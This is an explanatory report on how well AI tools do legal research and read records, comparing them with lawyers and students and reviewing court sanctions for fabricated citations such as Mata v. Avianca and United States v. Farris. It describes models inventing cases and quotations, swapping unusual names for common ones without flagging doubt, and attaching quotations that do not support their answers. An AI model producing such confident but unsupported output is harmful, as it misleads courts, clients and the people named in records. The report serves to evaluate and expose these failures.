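Agents may fail half of their questions, but AI products did better than lawyers in a direct comparison a year earlier. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 American legal research questions with model answers for Vals AI's October 2025 report, *VLAIR*. Lawyers from another firm answered the questions within two weeks, using any tools except generative AI. Vals AI put the same questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

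Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, about the same as the legal products, but its score for sources was six points below their average.

The products scored higher than the lawyers on 150 questions. The report gives an average lead of 31 points where AI did better and nine points where the lawyers did. Taken literally, these figures would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the reported overall lead was five to nine points. The two averages must therefore measure something else, perhaps the best product's result on each question, and are a poor guide to the typical difference.

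The lawyers lost some points because of how they write. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they gave a short answer based on the statutory definition and one case. It scored 18% because it didn't explain the exceptions and relied on a weak authority. The AI products described the exceptions at length and scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero overall, which suggests they were less often completely wrong.

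The lawyers did better than the AI products when the question depended on context. One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised this as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

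ChatGPT also mixed the two behaviours that the reference and imitation hypotheses describe. Eight times it reported that it couldn't find the right documents, but it often answered from memory anyway, and some of those answers earned partial credit. A reader who skipped the warning might not know to check the answer.

### How AI can beat lawyers and still fail

The two Vals AI tests measure different things. In the 2025 comparison, an answer that reached the right conclusion but left out part of the model answer could get two of the three points for accuracy. If its sources and presentation were perfect, its total was:

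(2/3 × 50) + 40 + 10 = 83.3%

That is above the average for the lawyers and for every product, but the same omission could fail the answer under all-pass scoring. A product could average 78% without giving a single complete answer. The lawyers' 69% doesn't show how many complete answers they gave either, and their brief answers would probably hurt them on *Legal Research Bench*. The attorneys who wrote that benchmark averaged 536 words in their model answers, but they knew the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, which gave it more chances to mention a required point and the reader much more to check.

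The questions also differ in difficulty. The 2025 set included simple lookups, such as the current limits on campaign contributions, while the attorneys designed *Legal Research Bench* to require legal reasoning. The earlier questions also usually specified which jurisdiction's law to search, which made the first step easier.

The 2025 comparison is limited as evidence about lawyers and AI in general. All the lawyers came from one firm, and neither they nor the products could ask follow-up questions. Vals AI has a commercial relationship with at least one participant, and it let vendors withdraw their products before publication, so poor results could have been left out. The largest vendors were absent, so the results can't settle the dispute over Lexis and Westlaw that Magesh and colleagues began. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that earlier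 Vals AI tests had involved Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, vLex and Harvey. Some vendors had signed up for legal research in the earlier report but chose not to take part once it became a separate study.

### Randomised trials with law students

Most lawyers who use AI will work with it rather than compete against it. Randomised trials measure the effect of working with AI more directly, because chance decides who gets the tool. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial on legal analysis. Law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing which students had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

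Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *AI-Powered Lawyering* with two newer kinds of tool: OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. The first results appeared in March 2025, when LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reported that 127 students from two law schools had taken part.

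Each student did six assignments: two with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers assigned the tools at random and graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Because every student worked under all three conditions, a few unusually good students couldn't easily distort the comparison.

The AI tools improved quality on four of the six assignments and productivity on five, with statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%. They helped especially with complex work, such as writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. The students' analysis was deeper with o1-preview, while Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining reasoning with retrieval could bring larger gains, and research agents now do both.

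The trial could detect large effects but not small ones. If every student finished, there were about 42 pieces of work for each combination of assignment and tool. The trial also didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the students added by checking and correcting its output. Two law firms helped fund the trial. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent AI, gave the students free access but no money.

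Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a later trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. The trial also found that relying on AI did not weaken students' understanding of the law. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz, reports that students who used AI early on did better later, even after losing access to it. Schwarcz believes that these students had gained a better grasp of the governing rules and authorities.

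These gains are compatible with the low all-pass scores. A draft that contains most of the right law saves time for someone who can recognise what is missing. But the trials compared the average quality of law students' work, which can rise even if some of the work still contains a serious error. Experienced lawyers might gain less from a first draft but be better at spotting its mistakes.

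## Tests on deeds, land registers and company filings

Legal advice often depends on a record as well as a rule. A statute may let a tenant recover a deposit from the owner of a building, but only a deed or a register entry can show who that owner is. Rules cover many cases, and courts and textbooks repeat them, so a model can learn them in training. A record establishes one particular fact, which nobody could work out from knowing the law. For example, *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 1916 California deed for lot 12 on a map recorded on June 6, 1896, in book I of maps at page 25.

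Most register entries are arbitrary facts of the kind that models tend to get wrong, and many have never been online. A plausible guess is worthless here and can be hard to spot. A guessed lot number, for example, probably belongs to a real lot, so it looks valid but identifies somebody else's land.

Using a record involves finding it, transcribing it exactly and drawing the legal conclusion. Researchers have mostly tested these tasks separately. There is less evidence than for statutes and cases, and much of it comes from small samples and from small or old models.

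### Finding racial covenants in 5.2 million pages

Many American deeds once contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a property. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records. A 2021 California law requires every county to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has 24 million property records totaling 84 million pages, which would take one person about 160 years to read.

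Surani and colleagues worked with the county on 5.2 million pages, mostly from 1902 to 1980. Software turned the scans into text, and the researchers then compared five ways of detecting a covenant on 739 pages that people had labelled. These are the results in percent:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| Keyword search that allows misspellings | 99.2 | 89.8 |
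| GPT-3.5, no examples | 99.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 100 | 99.4 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task, here about 3,000 labelled pages. The fine-tuned model did best on both measures and cost an estimated $258 to run on the whole collection, compared with $13,634 for GPT-3.5.

The precision figures make keyword search look better than it would be in practice. About 70% of the test pages contained a covenant, but fewer than 2 in 1,000 pages in the full collection do. Keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the test pages without a covenant, mainly because errors in the scanned text made a racial term appear inside a garbled word. At that rate, it would flag about 1.5 million pages without a covenant in the full collection and about 7,000 real covenants, for a precision of about 0.5%. The actual precision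 would probably be higher, because the test included pages that the researchers knew were confusing.

The fine-tuned model's precision held up on the full collection after the researchers discarded every result with a confidence score below 75%. In a random sample of 200 of the remaining results, two were wrong. The researchers added the cutoff because the model had wrongly flagged clauses from the 1970s that *banned* racial discrimination, mostly with low confidence. These clauses used much the same words as a covenant, and the training data had contained nothing like them. Recall on the full collection is less certain, because the researchers had chosen many of the labelled pages by keyword and the test therefore contains few covenants in unusual language. County lawyers review every redaction, which catches false alarms but not missed covenants.

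All of these models are now old (GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2023), and the researchers left out GPT-4 because of its cost. The comparison shows that labelled examples help a small model, but it is a poor guide to what a current model could do without them. *Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (2025) reports a recall of 91.7% for a different system on deeds from Minnesota and Wisconsin.

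### Searching a company register

The answer to a question about a company may be spread over years of notices. Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, studied the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes legally binding notices of events such as foundings, changes of directors and bankruptcies. Their collection has just over seven million notices from 2018 to 2025, in German, French and Italian.

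Ordinary retrieval doesn't help find the ten cryptocurrency companies with the most share capital in a city, because no single passage contains the answer. Capozzi and Helbing turned the notices into a graph, a network of linked entries. Software copied the structured fields, and a language model extracted further people and companies from the free text. The software then merged different spellings of the same name. Every link between a person and a company includes a dated event, so an agent can follow a company's history from one notice to the next.

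On 60 questions, the average correctness score was 0.26 with the best ordinary search and 0.83 with the graph and agent. The researchers wrote the questions for tasks that a graph should help with, so the gap may be smaller for simple lookups. But the result fits the tests on statutes, where STARA also did better by recording in advance how provisions connect.

### When a common name replaces the real one

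Once someone has found a record, the next task is to copy it exactly. Westermann and Savelka (2024), in *Analyzing Images of Legal Documents*, filled in the first page of Ontario's standard lease with three sets of invented details. They made five versions of each, ranging from typed text to sloppy handwriting photographed in poor light with an old phone. GPT-4o had to extract 14 fields from each of the 15 images "exactly as they appear". It got 73% of the fields right, but the rate varied greatly:

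| Field | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Town | 100 |
| Province | 100 |
| Street name | 93 |
| Postal code | 60 |
| Landlord's last name | 53 |
| Street number | 27 |

The model did best on details it could partly guess, such as town names. The towns were real places in Ontario, including Toronto and Hamilton, so a few legible letters were enough to identify them. The model could not work out a street number from a few digits in the same way, and some of the handwritten numbers were hard to read.

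Guessing led to errors in names. GPT-4o often changed unusual names into common ones, such as "Jame" to "Jane", "Wane" to "Wayne" and "Douglasson" to "Donaldson". It read the landlord's last name correctly in all five images with common English names, but in only one of the five with names chosen to resemble common ones. Because the substituted names are plausible, a claim form containing them would look normal even though it named the wrong person.

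GPT-4o copied every typed name correctly, including the odd ones, so it guessed only where the handwriting was unclear. Human readers do that too, but a careful clerk would mark the doubtful word. The prompt included instructions for reporting a missing value but not an illegible one. Fifteen images is also a very small sample, and some errors, such as "Farmer" becoming "Sampath", don't fit the pattern.

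Newer models still have the problem. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 systems on 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, which investigators use to identify victims. They measured the *character error rate*, the number of single-character corrections a transcript needs divided by the length of the original. The median rate was 1.7% for Qwen 3.6, the best language model that can read images, and 5.7% for the best traditional text-recognition program.

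That measure treats all characters alike. If a page has 2,000 characters and a model writes "Wayne" for "Wane", the error rate is only 0.05%, even though the transcript now names someone else. Gardella and colleagues found that the language models sometimes replaced words with others that fit the sentence, and that names and dates were especially at risk because they are hard to infer from context. The models also corrected the original spelling, although the prompt told them not to and gave them a marker for unreadable text. Traditional programs make more mistakes, but readers are more likely to recognize them. The analysis relies on examples, so it doesn't show how often the models get names wrong, and it covers only models that researchers can run on their own computers.

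*Lighthouse* (2026) reports that in pilot tests on handwritten papers for a civil rights archive, models' transcripts were fluent but less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. *ExtractBench* (2026) gives the example of a blurred list of 250 parties who must receive notices in a bankruptcy case. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, corrupted e-mail addresses in the first two entries, while a specialised extraction product copied all eight values correctly.

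Models do much better on simple fields in standard forms. In *Structured dataset of reported cloud seeding activities in the United States*, Donohue and Lamb (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to extract details from 836 reports operators had filed with the federal government. In a sample of 200, the model was right on 94.7% of the fields the researchers checked, including every year and state. But the state was easier to guess, since there are only fifty options and the file names often revealed it. The researchers didn't check the exact dates and target areas, which are harder to guess.

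### Land records in Bangladesh

A *khatian* is a Bangladeshi land record that lists the owners of a plot and their shares. Clerks filled in these forms by hand, and courts treat them as authoritative evidence of title. For *KhatianDoc* (2026), Hasan, Ratul and colleagues collected 107 khatians from one district. People transcribed every record, and a lawyer checked the transcripts.

The shares use an old system of fractions with its own symbols. A whole plot is 16 ana, an ana is 20 ganda and a ganda is 4 kora. An heir with 3 ana, 5 ganda and 2 kora therefore owns:

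3/16 + 5/320 + 2/1,280 ≈ 0.205, or 20.5% of the plot

The benchmark has four tasks. The model reads cropped images of the symbols, converts written shares into decimals, copies the record's fields into a table, and answers questions about the whole document. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | Symbols | Conversion | Table rows (F1) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
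| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 0 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 2.1 | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.1 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 5.3 | 25.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

No model read more than one of the 95 symbol images correctly. The conversion task didn't require reading images, because the prompt gave the symbols as text together with the rule. Even so, the models that gave a number were off by 0.40 to 0.42 of a plot on average. Always answering 0.39, the average share, would have produced an average error of only 0.24.

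In five of the question types, which make up 118 of the test's 300 questions, no model answered any question correctly. These types include questions that ask for an owner's share, require calculations with shares, or combine several entries. The failures are weak evidence about legal reasoning, since a model has to read a share correctly before it can calculate with it. The marking also required nearly the exact words of the answer key, and in the table task GPT-4o mini lost points for writing Western digits where the key has Bengali ones.

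On one part of the table task, guessing works almost as well as the best model. This part covers six fields at the top of the form, including the district, the subdistrict and the total area. All the records have the same district and subdistrict, and 65 of the 107 give no total area. A program that always filled in those two names and left the area blank would get about 43% of the fields right without looking at the page. The best model got 46%. Hasan and colleagues noticed the problem and don't count this score as evidence of skill.

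The results don't show how often a model misspells an owner's name or gets a plot number wrong, two errors that matter greatly in practice. The answer key replaces owners' names with numbered labels to protect privacy, and the score for table rows combines plot numbers with land class, shares and areas.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that the capability is absent. That conclusion is fair for these six models, but none was among the strongest available in September 2026. The models also had to give each conversion in at most 30 tokens and were not told to work through the steps. A stronger model with enough tokens to calculate might do far better at the conversions, although it would still have to recognise the handwritten symbols.

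### Quotations from firms' public records

A model can copy a record perfectly and still draw a conclusion that the record doesn't support. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, tested this while studying what outsiders can infer about a firm from public information. The test used 16 invented firms, each with public documents such as filings, job postings and interviews, and 128 questions about matters like ownership, finances and pending deals. Four models received all of each firm's documents and had to answer from those alone, support each answer with exact quotations, and reply "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient.

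The second column gives the share of answers that were correct, counting only answers whose quotations were all verbatim and which the scoring program could judge. The last two columns come from a blind audit of whether the quotation given for a correct answer established it.

| Model | Correct, of quote-backed answers | Cited answers with a quotation that was not verbatim | Quotation establishes the correct answer | The same, after adding articles |
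|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 1% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 3% | 48% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 50% | 21% | 27% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49% | 8% | 30% | 74% |

A verbatim quotation therefore did not reliably indicate a correct answer. Even correct answers often cited irrelevant passages. In one case, a model correctly answered that no funding round was being prepared but cited a sentence about the previous year's accounts. The legal research products gave similar unsupported citations.

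Many of the questions had no answer in the documents. For example, firms rarely state that they are not the target of a takeover, so a model that answers "no" will usually be right but will have no quotation to prove it. Al Ameen then added 64 articles and interviews that stated some of the missing facts in ordinary prose. The last column shows how much the quotations improved. All four models used evidence far more often when the documents contained it. When the documents had no answer, the models sometimes guessed and attached a quotation. Gemini did this least, and gave a definite answer to only 98 of the 1,842 questions that Al Ameen could score.

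Al Ameen also built a competing program that derives each answer from recorded evidence by fixed steps. It certified only 54 answers, of which 42 were right, 3 were wrong, and 9 were ones the scoring program couldn't score. The firms are synthetic, and two of the four models are small enough to run on a home computer, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real filings or to the strongest models.

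### Research in company filings

American public companies file their accounts, contracts and disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them in its EDGAR database. In an early 2025 study by Vals AI, lawyers scored 70.1% on research in these filings and the AI product Oliver scored 55.2%, according to a summary in Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that Oliver was the only product entered in this part of the study, so the result is better evidence about Oliver than about AI in general.

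Later tests on filings have no lawyers to compare with. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) gives agents access to EDGAR, the web and a calculator, and asks questions that a junior financial analyst might have to answer. An answer that gets an essential fact wrong earns nothing. On October 29, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. The best scores by type of question suggest that agents find and summarise filings well but have trouble combining them:

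| Type of question | Best score, % |
|---|---|
| Analysing earnings reports | 84.8 |
| Analysing disclosures | 74.5 |
| Comparing similar companies | 52.0 |
| Comparing past takeovers | 49.8 |
| Building a financial model | 34.5 |

Progress is hard to measure from these scores because Vals AI made the test more difficult between versions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 led the first version with 48.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 led a later version with 64.4% in June 2026.

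One published question asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay customers a rebate for 2025 or 2020. Insurers generally owe a rebate if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. Centene's filings show costs of $157.7 billion and premiums of $171.6 billion for 2025, or 91.9%, and the figure for 2020 is 86.2%. The model answered that Centene as a whole owed no rebate in either year, and its answer passed every check. The figures in the short answer are correct, but they don't settle whether any rebate was due, because the law applies the threshold to separate plans and states. The model noted this, and added that Centene had recorded a liability of $294 million under the rule at the end of 2025. A lawyer might therefore answer "yes, on some plans".

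Long filings also make retrieval harder. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) found that the standard method of cutting a document into fixed-size passages failed on SpaceX's IPO filing. A footnote often means nothing without its table, so the study added a description of the context to each passage.

### Court dockets and title searches

A docket is a court's running list of what happened in a case. Researchers use language models to read dockets in bulk, but few studies measure how accurately the models do so. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) used a language model to read the documents of 102,721 American civil cases and record who had won. When a document was too long, the researchers kept only its beginning and end, where a ruling usually appears.

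*From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026) uses hand-written matching rules instead of ready-made language models on criminal dockets from Louisiana. Clerks there use their own shorthand, so a finding of probable cause may appear as "CFPRC" or "P.C.", and the paper predicts that ready-made models would be unreliable without a lot of tuning. A check of 100 entries processed with the rules found no errors.

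The evidence is thinnest for title searches, in which someone traces a property's ownership from deed to deed and looks for mortgages and other claims against it. Published tests of this work are hard to find. *KhatianDoc* covers single records, not a chain of them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) covers a fairly close subject, testing whether models could locate 43 old grants from their written descriptions. Some did as well as a trained specialist or better, and combining five answers from one model reduced the average error to 19 kilometres. That may be accurate enough for historical research, but a buyer needs to know exactly which land the seller owns. These tests also don't measure the consequences of omissions in a title search, where one missed deed or mortgage can lead to a wrong conclusion about who owns the property or what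 the buyer has to pay.

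## Court decisions on fabricated authorities

The opposing side in a case benefits from exposing a false citation, and the judge may have to rely on it, so both have a reason to check it, whereas a mortgage missed in a records search may stay hidden for years. Court decisions therefore document something benchmarks can't, which is the errors that people made in real disputes and that got past whoever signed the filing.

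### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes it in detail. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyers had only a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Their brief cited and quoted from at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

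Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. The passenger's lawyers then filed purported copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. This fits the imitation hypothesis, which predicts that a model asked for a source will produce text in the form of one.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He found that they acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others challenged them.

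A similar case came shortly before *Mata*. In April 2023, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Invented citations are also older than language models. Liu and colleagues mention one from 2009, but describe such cases as rare at the time.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions on fabricated authorities in April 2025 because there was little data on how common the problem was. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he finds the decisions through referrals and targeted searches, and that software extracts and tags the details. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

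For Charlotin to include a decision, it must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and describes this as a personal judgment call. Each entry is a decision, which may end in a warning or no penalty. A false citation doesn't count if the lawyer withdraws it and the judge never mentions it.

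The database has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | 206 |
| December 2025 | about 712 |
| Early March 2026 | 982 |
| April 2026 | over 1,300 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from MPR News (2025) and the March figure from eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the October entries.

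The total is still rising, but the number of new cases each quarter may be falling. Robert reports 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases "all things considered".

Some of the fall is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the database. The quarterly figures seem to be based on decision dates, because the database grew by 150 entries after October 10 but has only 117 decisions dated since October 1. The four quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. In December 2025 the database had only about 712, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the 944 later. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

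Decisions also come well after the filings they discuss, so those of late 2026 may partly reflect the models of 2025.

### Who files them

Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves were responsible in 885 and lawyers in 587. The lawyers' share has stayed at about 40% since October 2025, even though the number of cases has grown several times over. By year of decision, entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

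*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of its entries as involving unrepresented people and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the percentages don't show which group makes more errors.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, examined which lawyers were involved in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days.

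Small firms have fewer people to check a brief and, as in *Mata*, may not be able to afford the best databases. But the figures can't show that their lawyers are more careless. Small firms may write a large share of all briefs in the kinds of case that Pfefferkorn examined, and a large firm may catch the same error before filing. Plaintiffs' lawyers may appear more often in the figures because the companies they sue can pay someone to check every citation.

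### Which tools they used

Courts usually don't find out which tool a lawyer used. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 117 name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. Results were similar in Pfefferkorn's smaller sample, where 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw products.

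ChatGPT's lead may only reflect how many people use it. The entries for legal products may also mislead, since a lawyer who used several tools has a reason to blame the most respectable one. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer named the legal products Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not determine which tool produced the errors. A Mississippi entry from May 2026 lists both Fastcase, a legal research service, and Google's AI.

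Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that a legal AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Eight filings ended up citing authorities that didn't exist.

Some people who cite fabricated cases may hardly notice that they are using AI. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found the writing assistant Grammarly among the tools used in these incidents. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

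### Invented, misquoted and misrepresented

The 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026 give a rough idea of the errors that courts find. An entry can contain more than one kind:

| Kind of error | Entries, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Something invented, usually a case | 42 |
| A real authority misrepresented | 28 |
| A false quotation | 14 |

Only one of the 50 lists a misrepresented authority but nothing invented and no false quotation. This is probably because an invented case or quotation makes the court suspicious, and someone then reads the other authorities closely. It seems unlikely that people using AI misrepresent real cases mainly when they also cite fake ones, so filings that only misrepresent real cases probably mostly escape notice.

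Tests of models support this explanation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found far more unsupported citations than invented provisions. Those citations were to statutes, while most of the court entries in the database concern cases, but the paper's results still differ greatly from the database.

Liu and colleagues give examples of the subtler errors. One filing cited the Supreme Court decision *Chambers v. NASCO* for a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct, but the sentence doesn't appear in the decision. Another cited the Pennsylvania case *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must show about the exact words of a defamatory statement, a question the court didn't rule on. Both cases are real, so the errors can be found only by reading the opinions.

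### Real cases and a legal product

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that these errors can also come from a product built for lawyers. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes and was appealing the longer sentence he received for having a leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer's staff member uploaded case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, then used the same process for a reply brief.

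The judges became suspicious when they saw the name of the file, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found that the sources cited were all real, but three quotations didn't appear in them or, as far as the judges could tell, anywhere else.

The brief also misstated two precedents. It claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence of this kind in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did overturn such a sentence, but because of how the trial court had counted the participants. The brief claimed that there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although the defendant had conceded doing so.

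The lawyer admitted that the false quotations came from AI and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The decision is good evidence that access to a legal database does not prevent false quotations, as Magesh and colleagues had found in their tests of earlier products. It can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors. The court did not examine how the errors arose, so they could have come from the search, the model or both. Demir mentions a possibly similar case, in which a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

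### A suspension in Ohio

On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in 2025 the lawyer filed a brief with AI errors in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. About two weeks later, the city told the federal court that the brief contained false quotations and four cases that didn't exist.

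The court ordered the lawyer to provide the four cases or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases that had different courts or years, or slightly different names, before admitting that she had used AI and couldn't find the originals. The court also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases, and ordered her to pay $7,500.

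The suspension was only partly about AI. It covered five client matters, including one in which a couple won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against the lawyer, and she had failed to pay court-imposed penalties. The case is therefore a misleading example of the usual punishment for a false citation. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as leading to a professional sanction and 158 with a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

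Courts often punish lawyers more severely for how they respond once fabricated citations are discovered than for the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft most or all of a brief, had not checked it and had not been forthcoming about it. According to Vaquill, the court said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had responded honestly. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

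### Corrections that leave the false law in place

Removing a fake citation doesn't correct the claim it supported. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations and legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted having used AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version. The new version removed the quotation marks around the false passages but still described the cases wrongly.

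In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that led to the payment of $110,204, fake cases were removed from a brief, but the statements of law that had relied on them stayed. The court called this a coverup.

Both corrections made the problem harder to detect, because checking an uncited statement of law may require researching the whole question, while a reader can look up an invented case in a minute.

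### Errors by government lawyers and judges

Government lawyers have also submitted fabricated material to courts. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a former Assistant United States Attorney had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, which he had produced with generative AI.

Errors have also appeared in judges' own orders. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal court reversed a judgment in May 2026. Charlotin's entry attributes one invented case and one misrepresented rule to both a lawyer and the judge. The use of AI in *Contreras* is an inference.

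An error in a judge's order is more serious than one in a brief, because it can decide the case and later readers will treat the order as law. Even a decision that punishes someone for a fake citation can spread it, because a search will now find the citation in a genuine court opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that legal research platforms have begun to put clear warnings on opinions that mention hallucinated authorities.

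### New rules on checking

Courts and regulators have responded with rules about verification:

- Florida now requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library.
- Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.
- California requires its courts to have policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. Its State Bar has proposed that lawyers must verify their authorities.
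- The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for everyone who files there and decided against it.

Some courts impose requirements only on people who have already made a mistake. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practicing before it for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years.

These rules largely repeat duties that lawyers already had. The Sixth Circuit stressed in *Farris* that lawyers must verify what they submit, whatever tools they use. A certificate may remind someone to check, and it makes a false filing easier to punish. But Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign one and still file an unchecked brief. The rules can do even less for unrepresented people, who may not know that a model can invent a case and often can't afford a commercial database to check it.

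### Can software do the checking?

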